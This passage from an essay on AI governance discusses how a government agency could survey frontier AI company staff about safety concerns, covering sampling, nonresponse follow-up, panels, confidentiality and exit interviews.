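To estimate reliably what share of staff hold a given view, a government would first need a full list of technical staff, including contractors, with each person's team, seniority and start date. LinkedIn is a poor substitute, since it mixes engineers with salespeople and depends on people updating their profiles. But a list of everyone who works on frontier models would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and rival recruiters. The company could replace names with numbers and pass on the invitations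 itself, though it would then know whom the government had chosen.

The agency could draw people at random from that list, within each team and level of seniority, so that neither heavy users nor the most vocal staff dominate. To estimate a share to within five percentage points in a technical staff of 2,000, it would need about 320 answers. If half of those invited responded, it would have to invite 640 people, which is far too many for monthly interviews but possible for a short questionnaire once or twice a year. Many respondents would know little about the newest model, so the agency would still need separate interviews with the few who use it.

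It should also pick a random sample of the people who don't respond and try much harder to get answers from them. If Field and colleagues had managed to interview 30 of their missing 157, and 12 of those had shared the concern, their best estimate would have been that about 45% of everyone invited shared it. This takes far less work than pursuing everyone, but employees may resent repeated requests, and pressure to take part can produce bland answers.

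Surveying the same people each time, as a panel, would reveal the effect of departures. In the company of 100, 80 people were there for both surveys, and 15 of them were worried each time. A panel would show no change in opinion, while two separate surveys would show a fall of 13 points. However, the agency would have to link each person's answers over time, so it couldn't promise complete anonymity. It would also have to add new hires regularly, or the panel would gradually become a survey of long-serving staff.

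An outside body could hold the key that links names to answers and give officials only totals for large groups. In the United States, a federal statistical agency might suit this role. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act bars agencies from using data collected under a statistical pledge for non-statistical purposes without the respondent's consent, and staff who disclose such data can go to prison. That is a stronger promise than an AI regulator could make. But it would prevent officials from following up an alarming answer unless the employee agreed, so the form should include a box to tick for people willing to talk to an investigator. Storing everything in one place also creates a target for hackers, whichever body holds the data.

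Interviews with people who have left would recover some of what surveys of current staff miss. An agency should approach everyone who leaves a technical job, including the many who never speak publicly about it, because those who do are probably the most alarmed. It should interview them within weeks, before what they know goes out of date. Their answers may also be biased, since some are angry, some have joined a competitor and many still own shares. Confidentiality agreements may still limit what they can say. If a leaver had been on the panel, the agency could compare their answers from before and after they left. If people regularly described the same test or incident more harshly after leaving, the agency would have a rough measure of how much current staff were holding back.
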